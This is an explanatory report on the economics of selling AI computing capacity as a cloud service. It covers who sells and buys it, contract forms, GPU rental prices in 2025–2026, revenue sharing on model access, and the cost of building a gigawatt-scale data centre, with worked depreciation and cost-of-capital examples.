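# Selling AI computing capacity as a cloud service: the business model and its returns

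## Who sells AI computing capacity, and the terms needed to judge them

AI computing capacity is rented time on computers built to train and run artificial intelligence models. The owners keep these computers in data centres, large buildings with extensive power and cooling, and customers use them over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have rented out ordinary computing this way for years as cloud services. AI has made the business bigger and much more expensive to be in. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent a record $51.4 billion on long-lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026, as Gerut reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026).

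### What a customer rents

The core of the product is the accelerator, a chip built for AI work. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Amazon has one called Trainium. A single chip is not much use by itself, so the seller mounts several in a server, joins thousands of servers with a fast network, adds storage, power and cooling, and employs people to replace broken parts. The customer's engineers log in remotely to load their data and programs, and the customer pays for the time. The seller keeps the hardware, which is some years older when the contract ends.

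Customers use AI computing capacity to train models, which can occupy a whole site for weeks or months, and to run finished models to answer requests, which the industry calls inference. OpenAI, for example, trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Oracle's site in Abilene, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of Oracle's September 2026 call with analysts. Between June and August, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity to its customers, containing more than 300,000 GPUs, about 131,000 of them at Abilene. Sellers often measure capacity in megawatts, by the electricity it can draw. Many customers need far less capacity and don't use servers directly. They send text to a model that the seller runs and pay by the amount of text it processes.

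Renting a machine can cost less than owning one if a firm doesn't need it all the time. Suppose a machine costs $100, lasts five years and needs $5 a year for electricity and upkeep. Owning it costs $25 a year, including a fifth of the purchase price, and the owner bears most of that even when the machine is idle. If a seller charges $35 for a full year's use of the same machine and proportionally less for part of a year, a firm that needs it two-fifths of the time pays $14 and saves $11. Owning becomes cheaper only if the firm keeps the machine busy more than about 71% of the time, and that threshold is higher if the firm expects a return on the $100 it has tied up. Real sellers usually charge more per hour for short rentals, which reduces the saving, but few firms have enough steady AI work to come close to the threshold.

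A seller can keep its machines busier than a single customer could, because it has many customers to fill them. Oracle put its GPU utilisation, the share of capacity that is sold and paid for, at 97.9% for the June to August quarter, though that figure probably owes more to very large long-term contracts than to pooling small customers. Renting also spares a firm the wait for a building with enough power, and it leaves the seller with the risk that a better chip comes out next year. The companies that train the largest models could fill almost any machine they owned, but they tend to lack the cash to buy hundreds of thousands of chips at once and the sites with enough power to run them.

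### The sellers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest of the established cloud companies. Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 39% from a year earlier. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the same quarter, up 48%. This was the first time Microsoft had published a quarterly dollar figure for Azure, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026). Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion, up 103%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Oracle, long known for database software, is the smallest of the four and the fastest growing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) gives its cloud infrastructure revenue for June to August 2026 as $7.39 billion, up 121%.

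Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hyperscalers, meaning they run data centres on a global scale and fund them largely from other profitable businesses, such as retail, software and advertising. Oracle fits this definition poorly. It also has an older business, but in a single quarter its capital spending was $28.5 billion, more than the entire company's revenue of $19.3 billion.

Meta and SpaceX first built computing capacity for their own use. SpaceX has the data centres behind the chatbot Grok, and it now leases capacity to Google and to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The SpaceX segment that includes this business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the previous quarter's, Gerut reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). Leasing accounts for only part of that total, because the segment also includes Grok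 and the social network X. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is also a hyperscaler, but in July 2026 it was still only exploring sales of capacity, as its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed, according to Dina in *Zuckerberg* (2026).

The remaining sellers are the neoclouds, younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 168%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Nebius, based in Amsterdam, is smaller but growing faster. Its third-quarter revenue rose 571% to $981 million, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3*. Neoclouds have no advertising or software profits to fund construction, which limits what they can sell. They cannot finance a large cluster of chips until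 a customer has signed up for several years, according to *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

These revenues aren't directly comparable. AWS sells ordinary servers, storage and databases as well as AI capacity, and the Google Cloud figure includes office software. Microsoft also reports a larger figure in its *FY27 Q1* results, $63.9 billion for "Microsoft Cloud", which includes subscriptions to programs like Word and Excel and is nearly double Azure's revenue. The neoclouds' figures come closest to pure sales of AI capacity. Together AWS, Azure and Google Cloud took in about 24 times as much as CoreWeave and Nebius in the third quarter. The ratio for AI capacity alone must be lower, but these figures aren't detailed enough to calculate it.

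### The buyers

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, sign some of the largest contracts. Oracle has a $664 billion backlog of signed contracts that it has yet to deliver, and nearly half of it, or roughly $300 billion, comes from one contract with OpenAI, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云基础设施业务激增121%，驱动业绩超预期* (2026).

Other large technology companies also buy capacity, and several of them sell it too. Google rents from SpaceX. Meta, which was then considering becoming a seller, contracted for more than 5 gigawatts (5,000 megawatts) from cloud companies and data-centre landlords in the first half of 2026, by the estimate of Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Amazon signed new AWS agreements in the autumn with customers including Meta, Nvidia and Oracle. Adding up every seller's revenue would therefore overstate the size of the market, because some capacity would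 count twice, once when its owner rents it to another cloud company and again when that company sells it on.

Ordinary businesses are a third kind of customer. Amazon's list includes the telephone company Verizon, the payments company Stripe, the video-call company Zoom and a university medical centre. Firms like these often buy access to finished models instead of machines. Amazon sells this access through a service called Bedrock, and the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, spent nearly seven times as much on it as they had a year before. Governments also buy, and NATO, the military alliance, is on the same list.

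The mix of customers matters to a seller. A frontier lab can fill a new site with one contract, but if the lab runs short of money, the site is left empty. Ordinary businesses take longer to win over and are less likely to leave all at once. Some sellers also have a stake in their customers' financial health because they own part of them, as Amazon does with Anthropic and Microsoft does with OpenAI.

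### Profit, cash and return on a $100 machine

The machine from the rental example illustrates the accounting. Its owner buys it for $100 on the first day, rents it out for $35 a year, pays $5 a year to run it and gets five years of work from it. The example excludes tax.

The $100 is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last for years. For these sellers, that means chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. Accountants spread the sum over the machine's useful life, the number of years the owner expects it to earn revenue. The yearly charge is called depreciation, and here it is $20. Subtracting $20 of depreciation and $5 of running costs from $35 of revenue leaves an operating profit of $10. Operating margin is that profit as a share of revenue, here 29%.

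Free cash flow, by contrast, is the cash from running the business minus the cash spent on property and equipment, so buying the machine reduces it by the full price in the first year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $35 | $35 | $35 | $35 | $35 | $175 |
| Running costs | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 | −$25 |
| Depreciation | −$20 | −$20 | −$20 | −$20 | −$20 | −$100 |
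| **Operating profit** | **$10** | **$10** | **$10** | **$10** | **$10** | **$50** |
| **Free cash flow** | **−$70** | **$30** | **$30** | **$30** | **$30** | **$50** |
| Cash position since purchase | −$70 | −$40 | −$10 | $20 | $50 | |

Profit and cash both total $50 in the end, but the owner does not recover the money spent until the fourth year. Buying more machines each year prolongs the shortfall. If the owner buys one machine in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, the seven machines produce an operating profit of $70 and a free cash flow of minus $190 in the third year, even though they all perform as planned.

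Amazon's accounts have the same shape. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 39%. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon as a whole brought in $168.3 billion of cash from its operations and still had a free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, because it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. A healthy business that is growing fast would produce numbers like these, and so would one that is buying too many machines. (The cash figures also cover Amazon's shops and warehouses, which muddies them further.)

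Operating profit excludes interest and changes in the value of shares a company owns, both of which can greatly change its final profit. Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter while its net income fell 24%, largely because it lost money on shareholdings that had produced a gain a year earlier, Xinhua reported. Such gains and losses have no bearing on whether data centres are profitable, so operating profit is the better guide there. Interest, however, directly affects that profitability. CoreWeave's net interest cost $846 million in the quarter, about 23 cents of every dollar of revenue, and the company made a net loss of $709 million.

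Interest is one part of the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require on the money they provide. Suppose the owner of the machine borrows the whole $100 at 10% a year and pays the lender the $30 of cash at the end of each year. The owner repays the debt during the fifth year and has about $22 left. At 20%, the owner still owes about $26 when the machine stops working, even though the machine, the customers and the operating profit are the same. The owner breaks even when the money costs a little over 15% a year, a rate called the internal rate of return.

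A more common measure is return on invested capital, because an analyst can calculate it for a single year. It is operating profit after tax divided by the money tied up in the business. In the first year the machine earns $10 on $100, a return of 10%. By the start of the fifth year, depreciation has cut its book value to $20, so the same $10 is a return of 50%. A seller with old chips will therefore look better on this measure than one with new chips, even if both paid the same price and charge the same rent.

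Anyone judging the business needs to know whether selling AI capacity returns more than the cost of the capital, and when an outsider can tell. This was easy to answer for the $100 machine because the example assumed it would rent for $35 in each of five years. Nobody knows in advance what a real machine will rent for, or for how long. If customers stop wanting the machine after the third year, its owner has collected $90 after operating costs on a $100 purchase, and has lost money even before paying interest. The accounts for those three years still show $10 of operating profit a year, and the loss appears only when the owner writes off the $40 still on the books.

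Fast growth makes this harder to spot. When a seller doubles its purchases every year, more than half of its machines are less than a year old, and nobody yet knows what they will earn in their fourth and fifth years. An outsider can be certain only once the machines reach the end of their working lives, by which time the seller has paid for several more generations of them. Until then, the outsider has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the rent that older chips still fetch and the terms on which customers have committed to pay.

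## Choosing what to sell: bare machines, managed services or model access

An owner of AI chips can lease a customer an entire data centre and do little beyond keeping it running, or run finished models itself and charge for each answer. When planning its cloud business, Meta considered both renting out raw capacity, as CoreWeave does, and selling developers access to models on its own machines, including its Muse Spark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute*. More service usually brings in more money per chip, but the owner also risks losing more if customers stay away.

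### The products, from least service to most

The biggest deals cover a whole site or a large part of one. *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis' spring 2026 survey of the rental market, describes them as four- or five-year contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts, sometimes more. A hundred megawatts is enough for about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The buyers are mostly frontier labs, which negotiate the price and have a strong say in the design of the network and storage. They often rent the machines without the seller's software (known as bare metal) because their own engineers can get more out of the hardware. The lab usually has to pay whether or not it uses the site, so the seller's main risk is that the lab becomes unable to pay.

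Labs buy few extras with a site like this, except for ordinary processors. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, do much of their work on these processors, running programs and calling other software. Amazon has large deals to supply the processors to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026).

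A reserved cluster is a smaller version of the same thing, with perhaps 64 chips to thousands, booked for three months to three years. The typical buyers are younger AI companies and smaller labs, which also negotiate the price. Bargaining power has shifted considerably towards the neoclouds. Until late 2025 they competed hard to fill their machines, but SemiAnalysis found that by the spring of 2026 they could ask for more money up front and choose start dates that suited them.

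The customer bears the risk of idle capacity here too, and some customers have tried to pass it on. In spring 2026, when chips were scarce, SemiAnalysis heard of renters who divided up their clusters and sublet them. By December, some AI startups were subletting servers, and brokers believed they had reserved more than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

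Renting by the hour leaves the seller with the risk of idle machines, because the customer can leave at any time. The seller also sets the price, typically keeping it the same for months and changing it only when its machines are too empty or completely full. Many neoclouds rent by the hour to use up leftover capacity, although a few, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialise in it. Customers who rent by the hour from a hyperscaler often already have their data and other software there, and also pay for storage, databases and networking. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, found in 2026 that neoclouds charged roughly 40% to 70% less than AWS, Azure and Google Cloud for the same hardware on demand. The convenience of renting where a customer's data and software already are probably explains part of that gap.

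With managed training and inference, the seller also operates the software that spreads a training job over many machines, restarts it when one fails, and adds or removes machines as the number of requests changes. Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten and AWS run models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. AWS recently added two such models, Kimi and GLM, according to 龙's account of Amazon's October 2026 call with analysts, and it lets customers train private copies of some models on their own data. Customers who reserve machines pay for idle time, but the seller bears that cost when customers pay only for the work done.

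Suppose the $100 machine from the earlier example could earn $50 a year by answering requests around the clock, or $35 a year on a fixed rental. Answering requests pays better only if the machine is busy more than 70% of the time. Below 50%, the revenue doesn't cover the machine's $25 a year of depreciation and running costs. The seller can't raise the price to make up for quiet periods, because any competitor can download the same model and offer it for less.

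Access to a frontier lab's model is the product that includes the most service. Amazon offers it through Bedrock, Microsoft through Foundry, and Google through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex. Customers pay by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. The cloud company bears the risk that the machines sit idle, unless the lab has agreed to pay for them. It also does not fully control the price. On Bedrock, for instance, Anthropic is the legal seller of Claude and its terms govern the sale, even though the charge appears on the customer's AWS bill.

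Customers who buy model access are the most likely to buy other services. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in October that companies want to run models close to their data, and that the models then increase their use of AWS's ordinary computing and storage. He said revenue from both was growing at its fastest rate in years. That growth fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, because companies were also moving older software to AWS for other reasons.

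### Contract forms and the price of certainty

An on-demand customer pays the full posted rate and can stop at any time. Spot capacity is spare capacity that the seller can take back at short notice, so it is normally cheaper, but the discount can vanish when chips are scarce. In spring 2026, customers competed to pay AWS $14 an hour for each spot B200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

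A reservation exchanges that flexibility for a lower price. IntuitionLabs puts the discount for a multi-year commitment at 25% to 50% of the on-demand rate. Large reservations are usually take-or-pay contracts, so the customer owes the money even if the machines sit idle. The seller may also ask for a prepayment. In its contract prices, SemiAnalysis assumes a 25% prepayment on any rental of three months or more. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), IREN, a neocloud, has lately collected 45% to 55% of the cost of the chips before delivery, but only about a third from Microsoft. A prepayment reduces what the seller has to borrow and what it could lose if the customer fails.

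Cape Fear Advisors, an investment newsletter, used company filings and presentations to compare what neoclouds earn per megawatt of capacity under commitments of different lengths.

| How long the customer is bound | Yearly revenue per megawatt | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | About $40 million | CoreWeave's short contracts, third quarter of 2026 |
| 3 years | More than $20 million | IREN's recent contracts |
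| 5 years or more | $18.2 million to $18.7 million | Nvidia's contract with IREN |
| 5 years or more | $13.5 million on average | Contracts of Nscale, another neocloud |
| 5 years or more | $9.7 million | Microsoft's contract with IREN |

The table suggests that a five-year customer pays between a quarter and a half of the short-term price, but the longer commitment explains only part of that difference. The companies signed these contracts at different times and for different chips. CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July 2026, so a contract from before then looks cheap partly because of its age. Some companies also count only the electricity that the computers draw, while others may count the whole building's, and CoreWeave hasn't said exactly which it uses. The price difference between three-year and five-year contracts is small if Nvidia is the customer and large if Microsoft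 is. CoreWeave also gave some three-year renewals for older A100 chips on the terms it would normally give for one year. IntuitionLabs' range of 25% to 50% is probably a better guide to the discount for commitment alone, though it refers to posted prices, which large customers rarely pay.

A contract's end date can also overstate how long the customer is bound. SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google run to 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period, so Cape Fear Advisors treats them as commitments of about six months.

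A seller accepts the lower price because it can borrow against the contract. IREN pays a little over 7% on the debt for its Microsoft contract and 9% on debt for customers with weaker credit. A five-year contract lets a neocloud match the length of its loans to that of its income, and SemiAnalysis estimates that in most cases it locks in an internal rate of return in the teens. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the long contract with the neocloud and resells the capacity to a lab at a mark-up. The neocloud's lenders can then rely on a very safe customer, and the hyperscaler takes on the risk that the lab stops paying.

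Commitments have worked well for Anthropic so far. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue a year later. Anthropic attributed the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. But if revenue fell, the commitments would hurt Anthropic, because many of its computing bills would stay the same. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A take-or-pay contract shifts the risk of paying for idle capacity from the cloud company to the lab, which has no similar contract with most of its users.

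### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, has the longest price record of any chip still in wide use for AI. The prices below, in dollars per chip per hour, come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Each range covers the middle half of the market.

| Period | On demand | One-year contract | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | $2.70–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.60 |
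| Apr–Jun 2025 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| Jul 2025 | $2.25–3.00 | $1.70–2.00 | $2.79 |
| Oct 2025 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| Jan 2026 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| Feb 2026 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 | $2.83 |
| Mar 2026 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| Apr 2026 | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 | n/a |

The price of a one-year H100 contract fell gradually through most of 2025, as nearly everyone expected for a chip with newer and better successors. It then rose by almost 40% in five months, from a midpoint of $1.70 in October to $2.35 in March. By April it was about the same as two years earlier.

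SemiAnalysis gives several reasons for the turn. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and tools that generate images and video greatly increased the number of tokens customers used. Memory chips became much more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some operators delayed new data centres as a result, which kept capacity off the market as demand was rising. Labs also renewed their contracts for older chips instead of letting them expire.

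The composite index showed almost none of this. It was slightly lower in March 2026 than in October 2025. The index combines prices from many sources and gives the hyperscalers extra weight. Posted prices change late, and they don't show when a seller has run out of machines. Prices on new contracts and the availability of on-demand machines are better first indicators of demand.

In autumn 2026 the H100 still held its value. Neocloud customers were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If neoclouds charge 40% to 70% less than hyperscalers, as IntuitionLabs reports, a chip that a neocloud advertises at $3.53 would cost very roughly $6 to $12 an hour at a hyperscaler.

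Newer chips cost much more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the newer B300 at $10.85 on 28 November. These implied prices are estimates, not any one seller's rate. The AWS spot price for a B200 was $14 in the spring, but that was during the worst of the shortage.

Signs of a downturn appeared in late November. Some sellers had servers they could not sell and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX cut its rental price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. But in the week to 28 November, prices rose for the B200, H100 and H200 and fell only for the B300. A few weeks of mixed prices are not enough to establish a trend, but they matter more to a company that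 rents by the month than to one with five-year contracts, which lower prices will affect only when it signs new customers.

### How access to a model earns money

When AWS sells Claude through Bedrock, it charges a fee for running the model on its machines, much as it would for renting them out, and also takes a share of what the customer pays. Ontiveros and colleagues understand that Anthropic's agreement adds further terms that apply once sales pass certain levels. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* reports that, according to people familiar with Anthropic's finances, roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon has gone to Amazon. Gross profit here is what remains after Anthropic has paid Amazon to run the model.

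Suppose customers spend $100 on Claude through Bedrock, and Amazon's fee for running it is $40, which leaves $60 of gross profit. If the companies split that equally, Amazon collects $70 and Anthropic keeps $30, from which it still has to pay for research, training and staff. If the machines cost Amazon $30, including depreciation, renting them out for $40 would give it an operating margin of 25%. With its half of the gross profit added, Amazon makes $40 on $70, a margin of 57%. The fee and costs are invented, but the result is close to the margin of about 55% that Ontiveros and colleagues estimated for Bedrock in the first quarter of 2026.

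In the same example, if customers spend only $50 and Amazon's fee falls in proportion, Amazon collects $35. Its machines still cost $30, so its margin drops to 14%. A five-year take-or-pay rental would have protected Amazon from this risk. Labs like the arrangement because, although they pay more for each hour of computing, they reach the cloud's customers without signing another huge contract.

So far there has been demand for model access. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Bedrock brought in 37% of AWS's AI revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Bedrock made up only 4% of AWS's total revenue but 30% of the growth in AWS's gross profit over the year. At Azure and Google Cloud, renting out machines still brought in more than 80% of AI revenue, while Oracle and the neoclouds had almost no revenue from model access. These figures come from an analyst's model,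 not the companies' accounts, but they help explain how AWS could raise its margin while buying so many chips.

Anthropic's and Amazon's revenues overlap. When a customer spends $100 on Anthropic's models through AWS, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and records the cloud's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Amazon includes its income from the sale in AWS's revenue.

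A cloud company that owns its model, as Google does with Gemini, doesn't have to share revenue with a lab, but it has to pay for training. Alphabet records much of its spending on shared AI research outside the Google Cloud division, under a heading that also covers other costs and totaled $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Google Cloud therefore receives revenue from Gemini without bearing the full cost of creating it, which makes its margin look better than it would if that cost were included.

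Faster chips make the division of money between cloud and lab more important. Dolphin Research, which writes for investors, estimated the effect of moving a lab's model from Nvidia's H200 to the B300, which produces about eight times as many tokens for less than double the rent. The lab's gross profit per hour of use rises from about $1.40 to about $11.60, while the cloud company's rises from about $1.70 to about $3.60. The estimate leaves out the recent rise in memory prices, which would reduce the cloud's gain, and assumes that the lab can keep charging the same for its tokens. If competition forces token prices down, users will get much of the benefit. As long as token prices hold, though, a company that only rents out machines receives a small part of the gain from better hardware, and it would receive more if it took a share of the lab's sales.

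Until late April 2026, Microsoft was the only large cloud company with the right to sell OpenAI's main models. OpenAI's models became available on Bedrock the day after that exclusive right ended, according to GeekWire coverage linked from Bishop's *Amazon earnings preview* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions noted that AWS customers could then use GPT-5.5 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without going through Azure. OpenAI sells them on AWS through the same kind of arrangement that Anthropic uses for its models. By October, Jassy said, use of OpenAI's models on Bedrock was growing quickly.

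The change matters to AWS because it had depended heavily on one supplier. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that at least 80% to 90% of Bedrock's customers were using Anthropic's models. The change also took away one of Azure's main attractions, although Microsoft had by then begun to sell Claude too. When several clouds sell the same models, customers have less reason to choose a cloud for its models and more reason to stay where their data already is. This favours the companies with the most existing customers.

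The change's effect on the clouds' share of sales is harder to predict. OpenAI had been paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and Anthropic told some investors that it paid Amazon a substantially higher percentage on sales through AWS, according to reporting by The Information cited in Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*. Jassy expects six to eight frontier models of similar quality within two or three years. If he is right, labs will need the clouds' customers more than the clouds need any particular lab, and Amazon can defend its share. If one or two labs stay well ahead, they can ask every cloud for better terms.

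### Selling the chips themselves

Google and Amazon designed their accelerators mainly to lower their own costs, but other companies also want to own them. A buyer has to house, power and operate the chips itself, and it takes over the risk that they will sit idle or lose their value early.

Google is further along, having licensed its TPU design for chips that Anthropic bought through Broadcom, a chip company. Meta first rented many GPUs from Google, then began using Gemini widely, and then signed a very large deal for TPU hardware. Ontiveros and colleagues suspect that one-off royalties from the Anthropic sale lifted Google Cloud's profit in early 2026. A fair comparison of its margin with those of other clouds would exclude these royalties, because they don't recur as rent does.

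Amazon began more cautiously. In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, who runs its chip design, said that Amazon was in talks to put Trainium in other companies' data centres, and pointed to growing demand outside the United States for computing under local control, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026). In July Jassy said there was a "real chance" of such sales, according to Chen's *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (2026). By October Amazon planned to begin sales in late 2027. Jassy described them as a multibillion-dollar business, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (2026) reports that Amazon has since started testing Trainium in data centres it doesn't operate, and that it intends to sell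 complete systems instead of separate chips.

In mid-2026, Amazon's chip business was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year. Amazon has yet to sell Trainium hardware to other companies, so that revenue is weak evidence of how many would buy it and run it themselves. Trainium also needs different software from Nvidia's chips. AWS can hide that difference from Bedrock customers, who see only the model's answers, but companies that buy whole systems will have to deal with it.

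The $100 machine shows roughly when selling is better than renting it out. For five years, it brings in $30 a year after running costs. If the owner's capital costs 10% a year, that income is worth about $114 at the start, so the owner should sell only for more than that. If the owner expects customers to want the machine for just three years, the income is worth about $75, and a much lower offer would be worth taking. A cloud company would also want the price to cover lost sales of storage, databases and other services, which a customer is less likely to buy once it has its own machines.

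The comparison changes if Amazon can't rent out every chip it can make. Jassy had said that AWS was already booked for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027. If AWS is short of sites and electricity, selling Trainium to companies that have both brings in money it would otherwise miss. If factories can't make enough chips, each one Amazon sells is one fewer to rent out. Google already faces that choice. Ontiveros and colleagues concluded that Google was not building enough capacity to supply its own models, its cloud customers and outside buyers of TPUs at the same time.

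## Working out what capacity costs and what price it must earn

An owner of AI chips needs to know their cost per year of use to decide whether to rent them out, sell answers generated on them, or sell the chips outright. Building and equipping a one-gigawatt site in 2026 costs roughly $40 billion. To recover that money and give investors a 10% return, the owner has to collect about $10 to $11 billion a year.

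### What one gigawatt costs

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs about $41 billion to build. Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, priced a 200-megawatt site equipped with Nvidia's GB300 chips. Five such sites would need about $28 billion of computing equipment, $11 billion of buildings and $2 billion of extra power infrastructure, and would use as much electricity as 850,000 American homes. The paper's March draft reached the same equipment figure by a cruder method, applying $40 million per megawatt to 70% of the site's capacity. Memory prices changed a great deal between the two drafts but the equipment figure didn't, so it is probably only approximate.

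The investment research firm Bernstein published a more detailed breakdown in October 2026, summarised in 财联社's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). It covers Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, which comes in racks (cabinets) of 72 GPUs. Each rack costs about $7.5 million, and one gigawatt can power 3,557 of them. The table multiplies Bernstein's prices for the parts of a rack by 3,557 and adds the firm's figures for the site.

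| Part of a one-gigawatt Vera Rubin site | Cost |
|---|---|
| GPUs, without their memory | $14.1 billion |
| Memory and storage | $6.4 billion |
| Networking | $4.2 billion |
| Other processors and rack parts | $2.1 billion |
| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion |
| Power equipment | $3.2 billion |
| Cooling | $1.8 billion |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | $3.2 billion |
| **Total** | **$39.5 billion** |

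Other estimates run from about $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Bloomberg Intelligence put a gigawatt in Abilene, Texas, at more than $30 billion, according to IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026). Bank of America's range is $49 billion to $57 billion, according to ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026). Nvidia's figure in 2025 was $50 billion to $60 billion, while Bernstein's was $35 billion. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon thought Nvidia was looking ahead to more expensive generations of chips, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

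Nvidia still expects more than Bernstein does. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia puts its own sales at about $25 billion per gigawatt for Grace Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. The Vera Rubin figure is higher than Bernstein's total for the whole site, including the building. Nvidia counts additional products, such as a separate processor for running models, and it benefits when investors expect large sales.

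Some of the disagreement comes from what people mean by a gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh and Bernstein count all the power the site draws. The research group Epoch AI counts only the power available to the computers, and it estimates nearly $38 billion per gigawatt for a site with Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to 格隆汇's *建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026). Cooling and electrical losses add 14% to the power such a site needs, so Epoch's figure is closer to $33 billion per gigawatt drawn. Comparing two estimates, or an estimate with a rental contract, first requires knowing which definition each uses.

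Running the site is cheap by comparison, at about $900 million a year in Epoch's model. Electricity accounts for $594 million of that, taxes $143 million, maintenance $120 million, staff $40 million and water $6 million. Bernstein puts electricity alone at $1.3 billion, because it assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and constant full power. Epoch assumes 8.3 cents and computers that draw 71% of their maximum on average. Neither estimate includes the salespeople, software engineers and support staff that a cloud company needs.

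Cheap electricity is therefore a smaller advantage than it might seem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, calculated that doubling electricity prices would cost an American site less than opening a year late.

### The yearly revenue that covers the cost

The owner pays for the site at the start and collects rent over many years, much as a bank pays out a mortgage and collects instalments. The same formula gives the yearly amount:

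**Yearly revenue needed = cost of each asset × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ), added up over all the assets, + yearly running costs**

Here r is the cost of capital, written as a decimal, and n is the number of years the asset lasts. Chips and buildings need separate calculations because buildings last much longer.

The formula reflects that investors value money less the longer they wait for it. If they require a return of 10% a year, $1.10 next year is worth $1 today. At a required return of r, a dollar that arrives in n years is worth (1 + r)⁻ⁿ dollars today, and a dollar every year for n years is worth (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) ÷ r dollars, which is $3.79 for five years at 10%. An asset that costs $3.79 and lasts five years must therefore bring in $1 a year, or about 26.4% of its cost. Bringing in 20% a year would only return the investors' money, and the other 6.4% is their reward for providing it.

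Suppose a gigawatt needs $30 billion of chips, servers and networking that last five years, and $15 billion of buildings, power and cooling equipment that last 20. The $45 billion total is a little above the estimates from Van Nieuwerburgh and Bernstein and below Bank of America's. It leaves some room for equipment that Bernstein's rack price excludes, such as external storage. The $15 billion works out to $15 million per megawatt, the middle of the $10 million to $20 million that companies building AI data centres estimate, according to *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* (Loynds, 2026). Running costs of $1.2 billion a year would cover electricity at about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour plus the taxes, maintenance, staff and water in Epoch's model.

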